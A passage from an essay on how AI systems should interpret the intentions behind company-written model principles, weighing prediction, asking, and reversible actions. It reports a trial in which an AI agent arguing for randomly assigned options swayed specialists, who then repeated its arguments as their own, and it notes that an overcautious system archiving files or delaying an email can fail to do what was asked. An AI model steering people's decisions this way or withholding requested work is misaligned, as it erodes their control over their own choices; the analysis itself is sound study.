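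Ekins's account of legislatures would favour the principles, since the group adopted them as its plan and a plan can have consequences that most members dislike. Dworkin would deny that the three had any collective understanding about the warning. Boghossian's primitivism does not settle this disagreement, because it concerns the contents of individual minds. He can say that each of the three had an intention with a definite content and leave open whether the company intended anything further.

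Wright's account is awkward here for a different reason. His C-conditions describe one person who attends to the question and grasps the concepts, and it is not clear who does this for a company. We might say that OpenAI judges when its approvers follow their usual procedure. If so, individual contributors do not have the authority over the document that Jones has over his shopping. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, told an audience at Yale Law School that he was speaking only for himself (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). His explanation of a passage might be excellent evidence of what he meant by it, but it wouldn't settle what Anthropic meant.

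OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real consensus, especially when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This suggests that some of the agreement did not exist until they wrote the trade-offs down. When nobody has yet written down a trade-off, the group may share only a general aim, like the council's wish for a peaceful park.

Companies also revise these texts, and a revision can be a correction or a new decision. In October OpenAI changed the control of side effects from a rule that users could not override to a default. Its changelog records this as a change, so the new version shouldn't be taken as what the company meant in March. When a company merely "clarifies" a principle after a puzzling case, it is in the same position as the designer who says she meant it all along.

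### Predicting, asking and keeping the options open

A model that meets an unconsidered case can do what it predicts people would say, ask them, or choose an action that leaves the decision to them. If a prediction has probability p of being right, a wrong one costs L, and asking costs A, then acting on the prediction is cheaper than asking when

(1 − p) × L < A

Suppose a system is 95 per cent sure how its designer would answer a question, and asking would take 5 minutes of her time. If it might wrongly delete a holiday photograph that she could download again in 20 minutes, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute, so the system should not ask. If wrongly deleting a contract would cause her 10,000 minutes of legal trouble, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 minutes, so it should ask.

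The formula depends on what makes a prediction wrong. If the designer had a determinate intent, the prediction is wrong when it departs from that intent. If she had none, the system must instead be predicting what she will decide or what she will regret. Her decision may depend on the wording of the question, in which case p has no single value. Acting on a prediction is therefore easiest to defend when her answer would report something she already intended and the system has good evidence about her in particular, since models still predict individuals much less accurately than averages. If she would have to make up her mind to answer, the system makes a decision that she might have wanted to make herself.

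Asking her requires no prior intent if everybody treats her answer as a decision, but it does if the system then records the answer as what she had meant on Monday. Asking also interrupts her, and whoever asks can influence the answer. In a randomized trial, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists, who did not know this, went along with the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

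More than half of the specialists rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. The specialists were choosing methods rather than reporting earlier intentions, and the trial did not test an agent that presented both options neutrally. Still, if a system asks the designer about the contracts and adds that deleting one would be sensible, the designer may repeat the system's opinion as their own. The system would do better to ask before it recommends anything, and to record how it worded the question.

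A model usually cannot ask the people who wrote its principles what they meant. The user who wants regional prices may remove the difficulty by explaining what he wants them for, but he cannot tell the model what OpenAI meant by its tobacco example. If the company's staff ever answer that question, they will do so in a later version of the document. Until then the model is like a court interpreting a law whose drafters have retired, except that it may have to apply its interpretation in thousands of conversations before anyone notices what that interpretation is.

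The third policy requires the fewest assumptions about prior intent. The system can move the accountant's copy to an archive without knowing whether the designer meant to delete it, meant to keep it, or never had an intention either way. OpenAI has favoured this policy for some time. An earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". In March 2026 OpenAI described guidance for models to minimize irreversible actions and favour reversible ones, but to balance this against finishing the job quickly and well.

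Keeping the options open has drawbacks that are easy to miss because each is small. The archive takes up space on a server that the designer wanted to clear, and if she never looks at it, the system has in effect decided to keep everything. If she did intend every second copy to be deleted, the cautious system has not done what she asked. In some cases, no neutral action is available. A model can hold back an angry email for an hour with little harm, but if the email contains a bid due at five o'clock, waiting until six takes the decision away from the sender.
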